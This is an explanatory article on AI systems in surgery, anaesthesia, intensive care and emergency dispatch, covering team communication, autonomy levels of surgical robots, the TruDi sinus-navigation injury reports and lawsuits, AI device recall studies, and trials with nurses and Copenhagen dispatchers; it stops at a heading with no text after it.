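# AI teammates in surgery and other time-critical medicine: what safety and assurance require

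## Surgical and emergency teams, and what an AI teammate is

Time-critical medicine is medical work in which a delay of seconds or minutes changes the patient's outcome. Surgery, anaesthesia, intensive care and emergency medicine all involve a lot of it, and teams do most of it. AI systems have started to forecast falls in blood pressure, warn that a patient is getting worse and suggest treatments, and a few laboratory robots can sew tissue while a surgeon only watches. An AI teammate is an AI system that does part of a team's interdependent work during the task, by informing, warning, advising or acting. Its safety depends partly on the software and partly on what people do with its output.

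Suppose a surgeon is removing a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, working through narrow ports with a camera and long instruments, and an artery tears. The surgeon presses on the tear with an instrument or gauze, suctions away enough blood to see, and tells the team. The surgeon must then decide whether to clip the artery through the ports or open the abdomen. Meanwhile, the anaesthetist, who keeps the patient unconscious, breathing and stable, gives fluid and drugs to maintain blood pressure and asks for blood. The scrub nurse hands over gauze and clips, and starts laying out the instruments for open surgery before anyone asks for them. The circulating nurse fetches missing supplies, phones the blood bank and calls for more help.

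That is roughly the first two minutes, though the order varies. Nobody in the room has all the information. Blood can collect outside the camera's view, in which case the anaesthetist sees the blood pressure drop before the surgeon sees anything wrong. A drape hangs between the anaesthetist and the operation. The scrub nurse cannot touch anything unsterile and the circulating nurse cannot enter the sterile area, so getting a clamp from the cupboard to the surgeon takes both of them.

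### What the team relies on

A shared mental model is the members' common understanding of the task, the plan and each other's roles. It lets the scrub nurse prepare for open surgery without being asked. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens without one. During heart surgery the patient receives heparin, a drug that stops blood clotting, and near the end the anaesthetist reverses it with protamine. Heparin always goes in all at once, but protamine has to go in over five to ten minutes because some patients react to it so badly that they can die. In one documented case a trainee anaesthetist gave the protamine all at once, although a senior anaesthetist was supervising. The drape keeps a surgeon from seeing such a mistake, so the operation continues unless someone speaks up.

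Team members also need to know who knows what. Psychologists call this transactive memory. For example, the anaesthetist knows about the patient's weak heart, and the circulating nurse knows which cupboard holds the vascular clamps. A surgeon who knows this can ask the right person straight away, which matters when there are only a few seconds to ask and get an answer.

Closed-loop communication means repeating instructions back. For example, the anaesthetist asks the circulating nurse by name for two units of blood, the nurse repeats the request, and the anaesthetist confirms or corrects it. (Closed-loop control is different. It means that a device measures something like blood pressure and adjusts the treatment itself.) Repeating instructions catches misheard orders, but not orders that were wrong to begin with. To catch those, someone has to speak up. Often this is a junior team member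 who must tell a senior one that something looks wrong, and many juniors hesitate because they might be mistaken and may well need a reference from that colleague.

An AI system fits awkwardly with these habits. It may have a second-by-second record of the patient's blood pressure but no record that the surgeon has just clamped a vessel, and the rest of the team may not know which of these it has. If it issues a warning, the team can't tell from its tone of voice how worried to be.

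### Teammate or tool

A suction tube is a tool that extends the surgeon's hand and behaves predictably. The AI coach that Seo and colleagues propose would watch the team and warn it when two members seem to be working from different plans. For each person, the program estimates how probable their actions so far would be if they believed the protamine should go in slowly, and how probable if they believed it should go in all at once. It multiplies each probability by how likely that belief was at the start, picks the likelier belief for each person, and raises a flag if the surgeon's and the trainee's differ. The coach is a teammate rather than a tool because its output depends on what the team does, and the team is supposed to change course in response.

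Seo and colleagues tested the idea on 300 computer-generated operations. In 155 of them, the simulated trainee had the wrong plan in mind. When the surgeon asked for protamine, before any harm was done, the program flagged 119 of the 155 (76.8%). Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where everyone agreed. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when a life is at stake, but this seems to understate the problem. If real trainees made this mistake once in a hundred operations instead of once in two, and the program performed equally well, only about one alarm in sixty would be right, and a team would soon start ignoring them. Seo and colleagues also assumed in the simulation that trainees with the right plan talk to the surgeon more, and the program has little other evidence to use before the request.

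In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experimental and field studies of people working with AI, in settings from video games to aviation and healthcare. They write that AI "should no longer be viewed as a tool but as a genuine teammate". They did not grade the quality of the studies, and this statement reads more like a recommendation than a finding. Their more defensible practical conclusion is that human-AI teams do best when people can predict what the AI will do, can change how much they delegate to it as the task progresses, and get cues about when to rely on it that don't add to their workload.

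The obvious objection to a hospital calling software a teammate is that some of the blame for a death will shift to something that cannot be held responsible. A nurse who hands over the wrong drug may lose her licence and may have to face the family, and she knows this while she works, whereas software has nothing to lose. In an opinion piece, *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, the trauma surgeon Jacobs (2026) asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer would answer for harm done by such a system, and wants that settled before anyone gets hurt.

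Software can be called a teammate because of the job it does, whether or not anyone could ever punish it. Other people's work depends on what it does, and they have to anticipate it and coordinate with it. Humans remain responsible, and a hospital can name the responsible people beforehand. *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends specifying an accountable supervisor for each automated function, along with its operating conditions, its known ways of failing and a plan for handing control back.

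This defence of the word works, but it does not solve a harder problem, which is that putting a surgeon's name on a form does not give the surgeon time to check what the machine is doing.

### Trust without time to check

*The Cognitive Transaction* (Warner, Stucky and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in anaesthesia. When a pulse oximeter, the clip on the finger that measures oxygen in the blood, reads 88%, every anaesthetist knows what that means and what to do. An AI system's estimate of a 0.73 risk of dangerous bleeding is harder to interpret. It comes from patients the anaesthetist never saw and from features he or she may not be able to inspect, usually has no margin of error, and concerns something that hasn't happened yet. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert on a ward can think it over or ask a colleague, but Warner and colleagues argue that in the middle of a bleed the time for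 deliberation is effectively zero. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiment, but this part of the argument depends on little more than how quickly the anaesthetist must act.

People in that position can trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The opposite error is to dismiss the output by reflex, which people learn to do after a long run of false alarms. Calibrated trust means relying on the system only when it is likely to be right.

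How often clinicians follow an AI system's advice is weak evidence of whether their trust in it is calibrated. If a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a clinician who always follows it will also be right 90% of the time, but one who overrules it in a random tenth of cases will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The power to overrule the system therefore improves accuracy only if the clinician can tell when it is wrong, which requires information the system lacks and time to use it.

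The patient's outcome depends on joint performance, meaning how well the humans and the AI do together, but developers usually report the accuracy of the software alone. Warner and colleagues point to early evidence, mostly from controlled settings, that some AI systems now do better alone than clinicians do when using those same systems for advice. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a review of healthcare studies which found that "strong complementarity", usually taken to mean that the pair beats both the human alone and the machine alone, was rare. Neither result comes from emergency surgery, where there is less time to combine two judgements and the problem is probably worse.

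### How much the machine does

In 2017 there was no agreed way to say how independent a medical robot was. In *Medical robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) suggested six levels of autonomy, loosely modelled on those for self-driving cars. They meant the scale to start a discussion, and it has since become the standard reference.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted the scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* and used it to sort the robots on the American market. They went through 37,981 records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, and found 49 surgical robots as of December 2023.

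| Level | Who does what | Surgical example | US-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The human controls everything | For Yang and colleagues, a teleoperated robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements | Outside the count |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot steadies or limits the movement | An arm that stops the tool from crossing a set boundary | 42 |
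| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon sets up and starts a specific task, and the robot carries it out | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water along a planned map | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan for this patient, the surgeon approves it, and the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon (hypothetical) | 0 |
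| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot able to do everything a general surgeon does (hypothetical) | 0 |

Dental implant surgery illustrates the step from Level 1 to Level 2. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes Level 1 robots that guide and restrain the drill while the dentist holds it, and Level 2 robots that drill the hole themselves while the dentist watches.

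The FDA has cleared more surgical robots since that count. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in late 2025 that the agency had cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, both of which a surgeon steers from a console. Nobody seems to have published a newer count by level. In September 2026, Prat, Francos and colleagues still relied on the earlier one when they wrote in *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* that no commercial surgical robot had reached Level 4.

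Others disagree, including Jacobs, who writes that robot-assisted surgery has already reached Level 4. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at Level 4. They say that pacemakers work at Level 5 "in all but name", since they sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Gumbs and colleagues consider who cuts the tissue, which in bone milling is the machine. Lee and colleagues also consider who chooses the plan, which the surgeon must approve before the cutting starts. Lee and colleagues' reading is closer to the original scale, which reserves Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions. Jacobs's example is a robot that removed gallbladders by itself, but no such robot is on the FDA's list.

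Researchers disagree even about the lowest level of the scale. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1 and keep Level 0 for surgery without a robot. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, is therefore at Level 0 in the first version and Level 1 in the second.

A high autonomy level doesn't mean that a robot uses much AI, either. The FDA filings mention machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, neither of them at Level 3. TSolution One follows a plan, and its maker doesn't claim that it has learned anything. A low level also doesn't mean low risk. Lee and colleagues say that risk depends on the procedure, and a program that only gives advice can kill a patient if the advice is wrong and a hurried team believes it. *The robotic PIANO* suggests describing automation by function as well as by level, asking whether the machine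 gathers information, analyses it, chooses what to do or does it. For software that never touches the patient, a hospital can learn more from the answers to those questions than from the level.

At Levels 2 and 3, the main protection is that the surgeon reviews the plan before the robot acts. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous machines. Such review works for a knee replacement, where the surgeon can study the plan in advance, but an artery can tear unexpectedly, leaving no plan to review beforehand.

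### Transparency, values, hazards and safety cases

Transparency is the information the system gives the team about its state, reasons, confidence and limits. In an emergency, this information competes with the patient for the team's attention, and a full explanation that takes twenty seconds to read may be worse than none. Warner and colleagues suggest a coloured flag on the existing vital-signs display, or a short phrase about rising bleeding risk that appears at a natural pause. They add that researchers would have to test such designs under simulated time pressure, because asking people at a desk whether they understand a screen shows very little.

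Ethical alignment means that the system's choices agree with the values that should govern the patient's care. Some patients refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, and some would risk death to avoid a severe disability. A doctor with an hour to spare can ask the patient or the family, but if the patient is unconscious and there are only two minutes to act, the system will follow whatever priorities its designers built in. The debate about values therefore has to take place long before an emergency.

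A hazard is a condition that can lead to patient harm, such as a blood pressure reading that froze thirty seconds ago while the display still looks normal. Most hazards in hospitals hurt nobody, because someone notices in time. Speed leaves people less time to notice. If a device adjusts a drug every few seconds using the frozen reading, the harm may be well under way before the anaesthetist looks up.

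A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For advisory software, the argument tends to rely on the claim that the clinician will catch wrong advice. That may well be true on a quiet ward, but in a two-minute emergency it depends on tired people under pressure, so the manufacturer needs evidence for it as well as for the software's accuracy. Such evidence is hard to collect because these emergencies are rare and hospitals can't schedule them, so much of it has to come from simulation.

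## AI that tells surgeons where they are: the TruDi navigation reports

Sinus surgery is a hard test of the claim that clinicians will catch a machine's mistakes, because the surgeon can't see much of the anatomy that matters. The surgeon works through the nostrils with a thin camera and long instruments. The sinuses lie against the eyes, the brain and the two carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. In places, only thin bone separates the instrument from the artery. The operation is usually planned and unhurried, but a torn carotid can cause a stroke or kill the patient within minutes.

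Many surgeons therefore use image-guided navigation, which shows the tip of the instrument on a scan of the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its navigation product, the TruDi Navigation System. Reports of malfunctions and injuries then rose steeply, as Reuters found in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Whether the AI caused any of the injuries depends on which part of the system went wrong.

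### How navigation works and where it goes wrong

The process starts with a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray of the head (an MR scan also works). In the operating room, a pad generates a weak magnetic field around the patient's head. The field induces a current in a small sensor in the instrument's tip, and the computer uses that current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second.

That gives the tip's position relative to the pad, but not relative to the scan. Linking the two is called registration. The surgeon touches points on the patient's face with a probe, and the software lines them up with the face in the scan. In the simplest version, if *p* is a point the surgeon touched and *q* is the matching point on the scan, the software looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that make the sum of the squared distances |*Rp* + *t* − *q*|² as small as possible. After that, a tracker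 fixed to the forehead corrects for head movement. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

Every step can add error. The scan shows the head as it was before the operation, so bone that the surgeon has since removed still appears on the screen. Registration uses points on the face, and a good fit there doesn't guarantee a good fit deeper in the head, where the danger lies. If the fit is off by one degree, a target 7 cm behind the face will be off by about 1.2 mm. Metal equipment can distort the magnetic field, and the forehead tracker can slip. The instrument may also be miscalibrated, so the computer has the wrong distance or angle between the sensor and the working tip.

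When the FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi in July 2023, it published a summary of the manufacturer's tests. The average error was 0.55 mm on the bench and 1.2 mm in a simulated procedure that included registration. The specification is looser, at 2 mm RMS (root mean square, the square root of the average squared error). A system can meet that specification and still be off by more than 2 mm quite often. If the errors are normally distributed in all three directions, about one reading in twenty will be off by more than 3.2 mm, which could matter a great deal next to an artery roughly 5 mm wide.

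### What the 2021 software added

In its launch announcement, Acclarent (2021) said two features, TruSeg and TruPath, use a machine-learning algorithm for planning and navigation. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan and uses the labels to warn when an instrument comes near them, according to NS Medical Devices, a trade news site. TruPath draws the shortest route that reaches a target without passing through bone.

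On this description, the machine learning interprets the scan, and the magnetic tracking locates the instrument, as it did before 2021. The system could therefore mislead a surgeon in two ways. It could show the instrument's tip in the wrong place, most likely because of a fault in tracking, registration or calibration. Or it could show the tip correctly but mislabel the anatomy around it, which would point to the AI. The separation isn't complete, because a software update can also break something it wasn't supposed to change.

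The FDA's summary gives no figure for how accurately the software labels anatomy, but it lists manual editing of the labels among the new functions in version 3. This is a sensible addition because surgeons can correct wrong labels they spot before the operation, though it helps less when a wrong label looks plausible.

### The reports and the lawsuits

TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent added the AI, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Reuters found that the FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of those cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid that surrounds the brain, through the nose.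 In another case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Nobody has confirmed these reports.

Both stroke patients had the same surgeon, and both sued in Texas. In June 2022 he inserted a small balloon into Erin Ralph's sinus to widen its opening. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him and that the resulting injury to a carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. She spent five days in intensive care, and more than a year later she still had trouble walking without a brace. Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023. According to her suit, her carotid artery "blew" and she had a stroke the same day.

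Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, that the surgeon warned of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent set "as a goal only 80% accuracy" for some of the technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting documents secret. The surgeon received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

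The 80% figure could describe a small error or a serious one, depending on what it measures. If it measures the overlap between the labelled artery and the real one, then for an artery 5 mm across, a label of the right size shifted sideways by 0.8 mm would score about 80%. Many surgeons could probably accept that error. If it means that the software labels the artery correctly in 80% of patients, then one patient in five goes into surgery with the artery labelled wrongly. The sealed documents may show which measure was used.

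Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were ongoing when Reuters published. It says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury.

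### Was the AI at fault?

Reports rose about ninefold, from eight in three years (fewer than three a year) to 100 in about four years (25 a year). But nobody outside the companies seems to know how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in either period, so outsiders can't calculate a rate per operation. TruDi went on sale in 2018, and a new device usually starts with few users. If surgeons used it three times as often after 2021, and were three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if the device were just as safe. Recalls and lawsuits tend to prompt more reporting, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about a single incident.

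The reports are also poor evidence of cause. The FDA warns that they often lack detail and can't establish blame by themselves. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI, and only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Closer inspection can shrink the numbers further. After at least 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, Medtronic reviewed the episodes and concluded that the device had missed only one. (Medtronic was of course judging its own product, and it declined to explain fully what went wrong each time.)

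TruDi has also shown instruments in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2019, more than two years before the AI was added, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because calibration problems made the system display the tip's orientation incorrectly, according to an FDA recall record (2020). In November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, it recalled another 1,543 miscalibrated suction instruments. The recall notice, republished from FDA data by the site RegDataLab (2021), lists damage to the carotid artery as a possible result. These faulty instruments were in circulation when the AI software came out, which makes it harder to attribute navigation errors from that period to the AI.

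A third recall is harder to classify. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers version 2.3.1 of the software when surgeons used it with a particular curette, a scraping instrument. According to the California Department of Public Health, the displayed position of the curette's tip differed from its real position, which could lead to a fluid leak, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The software was therefore involved, but the notice contains no evidence that the machine learning was at fault, and a wrong offset for one instrument would be enough to explain the error.

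Ralph's legal team was unsure at first what had caused her injury. In 2023 she asked a Texas court to let her question Acclarent under oath before she filed a lawsuit. Her petition listed three possible explanations. The surgeon might have been negligent, the doctor monitoring her nerves might have misread the signals or failed to pass them on, or the navigation device might have been defective, particularly because of its AI. Her lawyer told the trial court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. The appeals court refused her request in an opinion by Walker (2024), *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, because she hadn't shown why she needed the testimony at that stage. It made no finding about the AI.

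The AI may still have contributed to the injuries, but the before-and-after count can't establish whether it did. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument rather than the labels on the anatomy, so tracking or calibration looks like the more probable cause in many of them.

Better data could settle the cause of injury, at least for individual patients. Investigators would need a recording of what the screen showed at the moment of injury, the registration data, and a later scan showing the location of the damage. If the recorded tip position doesn't match the damage, the fault lies in locating the instrument. If the position matches but the software drew the artery in the wrong place or gave no alarm, the machine learning is the likely cause. If the position, labels and alarms were all correct, investigators should look at how the surgeon used them. They could also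 run the patient's original scan through the same version of the software and have independent specialists check the labels.

These recordings may not exist. According to the FDA's summary, version 2 of TruDi did not support archiving patient data, and version 3 added it. The FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023, after both women's operations. The system may have kept some other kind of technical log, but a hospital should be able to count on having records.

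To find out whether the AI made the device more dangerous on average, researchers would need the number of operations with each software version, with the AI features on and off, and the number of injuries in each group. They could then compare hospitals that installed the update at different times. The companies presumably have at least the sales figures, and publishing them would be an easy way to address some of the suspicion.

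### Recalls and evidence before sale

Two studies have looked at recalls across AI devices in general. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices on the American market to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Of all 182, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, about twice the share reported for all devices that took the same legal route to market. That route lets most manufacturers rely on similarity to an older device instead of testing the new one on patients.

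The comparison with other devices is less reliable than it looks because many AI devices are new. A device that has been on sale for eighteen months can't have a recall in its fourth year, so early recalls will make up a large share of the total whatever the quality of the products. A better measure in the same study accounts for how long each device has been on sale. By that measure, 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, a further 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. So recalls do cluster early, even if the doubling is partly due to the devices being new.

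Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as clearance year and manufacturer type. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest requiring tests on patients before sale, or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), somewhat weakens the evidence for this link. It followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap was much smaller in a model that took other features into account. For a typical device with no warning signs, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the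 uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Whether the software came with hardware was a stronger predictor. Such combinations, which include navigation systems like TruDi, had more than four times the recall hazard of standalone software (95% interval 1.9 to 10.7).

Neither study shows that a clinical trial prevents recalls. Careful companies may be more likely both to run trials and to build good devices. Also, a recall is not an injury, and a manufacturer that recalls promptly may be safer than one that stays quiet. The case for clinical testing before sale rests more on the fact that bench tests leave out the patient and the surgeon. For TruDi's version 3, the manufacturer told the FDA that clinical data were unnecessary, but the bench tests can't show what a surgeon does when the icon is 3 mm off. Such gaps are normal, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually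 tested on patient outcomes* (2026) indicates.

### Marks that the surgeon can check

Some surgical AI uses live video instead of an earlier scan. In keyhole gallbladder removal, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and spare the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Surgeons occasionally mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it, which can cause lifelong harm. Several research groups have built software that colours structures or zones on the video during the operation.

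This design removes much of what can go wrong in navigation. It needs no registration, no tracked instrument and no scan, which could be out of date. If the coloured patch slides off the duct and onto the liver, the surgeon can see the error. With TruDi, the surgeon can see the tissue near the instrument through the camera, but can see the artery behind the bone only on the navigation screen.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*, Madani and colleagues (2022) trained a program on 2,627 frames from 290 gallbladder operations to mark where it is safe to cut and where it is dangerous. It classified about 95% of pixels as experts did, but that figure is misleadingly high because most pixels in a frame are easy to classify. A stricter measure divides the area that both the program and the experts marked by the area that either of them marked, so that 1 is a perfect match. On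 that measure, the program scored 0.71 for the dangerous zone and 0.53 for the safe zone.

In an early clinical use, Nakanuma and colleagues (2023) ran software that marks anatomical landmarks during ten gallbladder removals at Oita University Hospital in Japan. An outside panel of surgeons gave its marking of the bile duct an average of 4.2 out of 5. This shows that the software can run during a real operation and produce marks that experts mostly agree with. The study was too small to show whether the marks prevent bile duct injuries, which are rare. If about 3 operations in 1,000 injure the bile duct, a trial would need roughly 31,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

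Surgeons are also limited in how well they can check the marks. They can easily see that a mark sits on a duct, but it is much harder to see that it sits on the right duct, and a surgeon who has confused the two will be reassured by software that makes the same mistake. The software uses the same image the surgeon sees, so scarring and inflammation that make the anatomy confusing for the surgeon probably cause software errors as well. Experiments with nurses and emergency dispatchers directly address the separate question of how readily clinicians give in to wrong advice.

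### Showing uncertainty and detecting faults

The November 2021 recall notice for TruDi's suction instruments warned of harm "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error". Preventing that harm therefore depends on the surgeon noticing a fault that may not be visible on the screen.

A system that only informs the surgeon should at least show its margin of error. The FDA's summary describes an icon for the tip and mentions no margin around it. A sharp icon looks exact whether the real error is half a millimetre or four, so a circle that grows as accuracy gets worse would be less misleading. Proximity alarms also need a margin, because they combine errors from the tracking and the machine learning. If the tip position and the labelled edge of the artery have independent typical errors of 2 mm and 1 mm, the typical error in the distance between them is about 2.2 mm (the square root of 2²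 + 1²). An alarm set to sound 1 mm from the artery would often sound too late.

A margin calculated at the start of the operation is no help if the tracker slips halfway through, so the system must also detect when it has become less accurate. Surgeons can already check this manually by touching a landmark they can see and looking at whether the icon lands on it. Software could do some of this checking continuously. For example, if the icon appears inside solid bone that nobody has drilled, something must be wrong. Two sensors mounted a known distance apart on a rigid instrument would reveal many distortions of the magnetic field, because the measured distance would change. These checks would miss some errors, such as a shift from one air-filled space to the next, and would raise false alarms where the surgeon has removed bone.

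When the system detects a fault, it needs a safe state that it can enter without adding to the patient's danger. For navigation, that is probably a blank map and a short message, since the surgeon still has the camera view and can stop. Manufacturers could test this before sale by secretly shifting the registration by 3 mm in a model head, asking surgeons to operate, and measuring how long the system or the surgeon takes to detect the error. TruDi passed tests of error handling, according to the FDA's summary, but the summary doesn't include how large an error must be for the system to detect it.

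## AI warnings to nurses and emergency dispatchers

An intensive care nurse can check an AI risk score against the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood tests. In 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study how people work with machines at Ohio State University, published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether nurses who can make this check notice and ignore wrong scores. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

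In one study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings for the others. The display always showed the patient's details, vital signs and lab results. In some cases it showed nothing else, and in the rest the AI added a percentage estimate of how likely an emergency was, annotations marking the relevant data, or both.

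Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well people could tell emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, so a 100% drop seems to mean that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger drop that they worried more about non-emergencies than emergencies.

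Nurses got some easy cases wrong when the AI gave a misleading prediction, though they should have been able to correct it. Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". Participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and the predictions seem to have changed how they read the rest of the data. Morey and colleagues don't think the participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

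Most participants were undergraduates, and the twelve licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would do. Participants also worked from records, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient. For both reasons, the loss may be smaller in a good hospital than in the experiment. But a nurse with several sick patients and alarms going off may study the data less carefully than a student in an experiment.

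### How a mostly accurate model can do harm

A hospital might accept some bad predictions if the good ones outweigh them. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, improves the nurses' performance by *g* when it is right, and worsens it by *l* when it misleads them. The net effect is then

*p* × *g* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *l* × *b*

where *a* and *b* are weights for how much each gain or loss matters to patients.

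The midpoints of the ranges above are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If the AI is right 90% of the time and gains and losses matter equally, the net result is 54 − 10.8, or about +43, which is a large benefit. If losses matter ten times as much as gains, the result is 54 − 108, or −54. The AI breaks even when losses matter five times as much. A ratio that high is quite possible, because a correct "low risk" label on a stable patient saves a nurse a few minutes, while a wrong one can let a patient deteriorate unnoticed.

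Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance in emergencies, because emergencies are rare. Imagine 1,000 patients, 50 of them heading for an emergency, and a model that is right about 900 of the 950 stable patients but only 30 of the 50 emergencies. It is 93% accurate. Yet for the emergencies, the average effect on the nurses is (30 × 60 − 20 × 108) / 50, or about −7%, so they would judge emergencies slightly worse with the AI than without it. On these numbers, the AI would have to be right about 64% of emergencies just to avoid doing harm there. (This is only an illustration. The 60 and 108 come from the most correct and most misleading predictions, and ordinary ones would probably influence nurses less.)

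### Testing people and AI together

Morey and colleagues conclude that developers must test an AI system together with the people who will use it. In their essay for AI Frontiers, they add that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, so a hospital can't solve the problem by restricting the system to senior nurses. They also want tests to include cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails, with separate results for each. They warn against relying on patches, because no test finds every failure and a patch can introduce a new one. They say developers should therefore measure whether users can notice and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

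They call their method Joint Activity Testing. It is slower and more expensive than running software on stored records, but most of their earlier studies needed only 20 to 30 participants, which seems affordable for a company that sells to intensive care units.

A joint test can't measure how often nurses will meet difficult cases, because the researchers choose those cases on purpose. To fill in the formula above, a hospital would need a joint test to measure the gains and losses. It would also need to measure how often each kind of case occurs through a period of silent running, in which the software processes live patients' data but nobody sees the output.

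### Listening for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service had already tested a model, first alone and then with dispatchers. The model analyzed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Every minute without cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and a shock to the heart lowers the chance of survival. The dispatcher has to recognize cardiac arrest from the caller's description, send an ambulance and explain how to press on the patient's chest.

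Dispatchers vary a lot in how well they recognise cardiac arrests. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* gives a range of 46% to 98% of arrests recognised. In an English study, *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, call handlers recognised 134 of 184 arrests (72.8%).

The Copenhagen software turned speech into text, and a second program used the text to estimate the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. It updated the estimate every second and alerted the dispatcher when the probability passed a threshold. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the dispatcher was given no reasons for the alerts.

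The developers first ran the software on recordings of old calls (108,607, according to the 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*). It caught 84.1% of the arrests, about ten percentage points more than the dispatchers had. It also correctly classified 97.3% of the calls without an arrest, a specificity slightly below the dispatchers' own.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then tested the same software on live calls. The software processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Whenever it flagged a possible arrest, the computer randomly either showed the dispatcher the alert or hid it. The main analysis covered only confirmed arrests that the software had flagged, 318 with the alert shown and 336 with it hidden.

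Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15), and a rough 95% interval runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with the alert. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest with or without the alert, although it appeared on average about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest. They gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it, which was not a significant difference either.

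### Four false alarms in five

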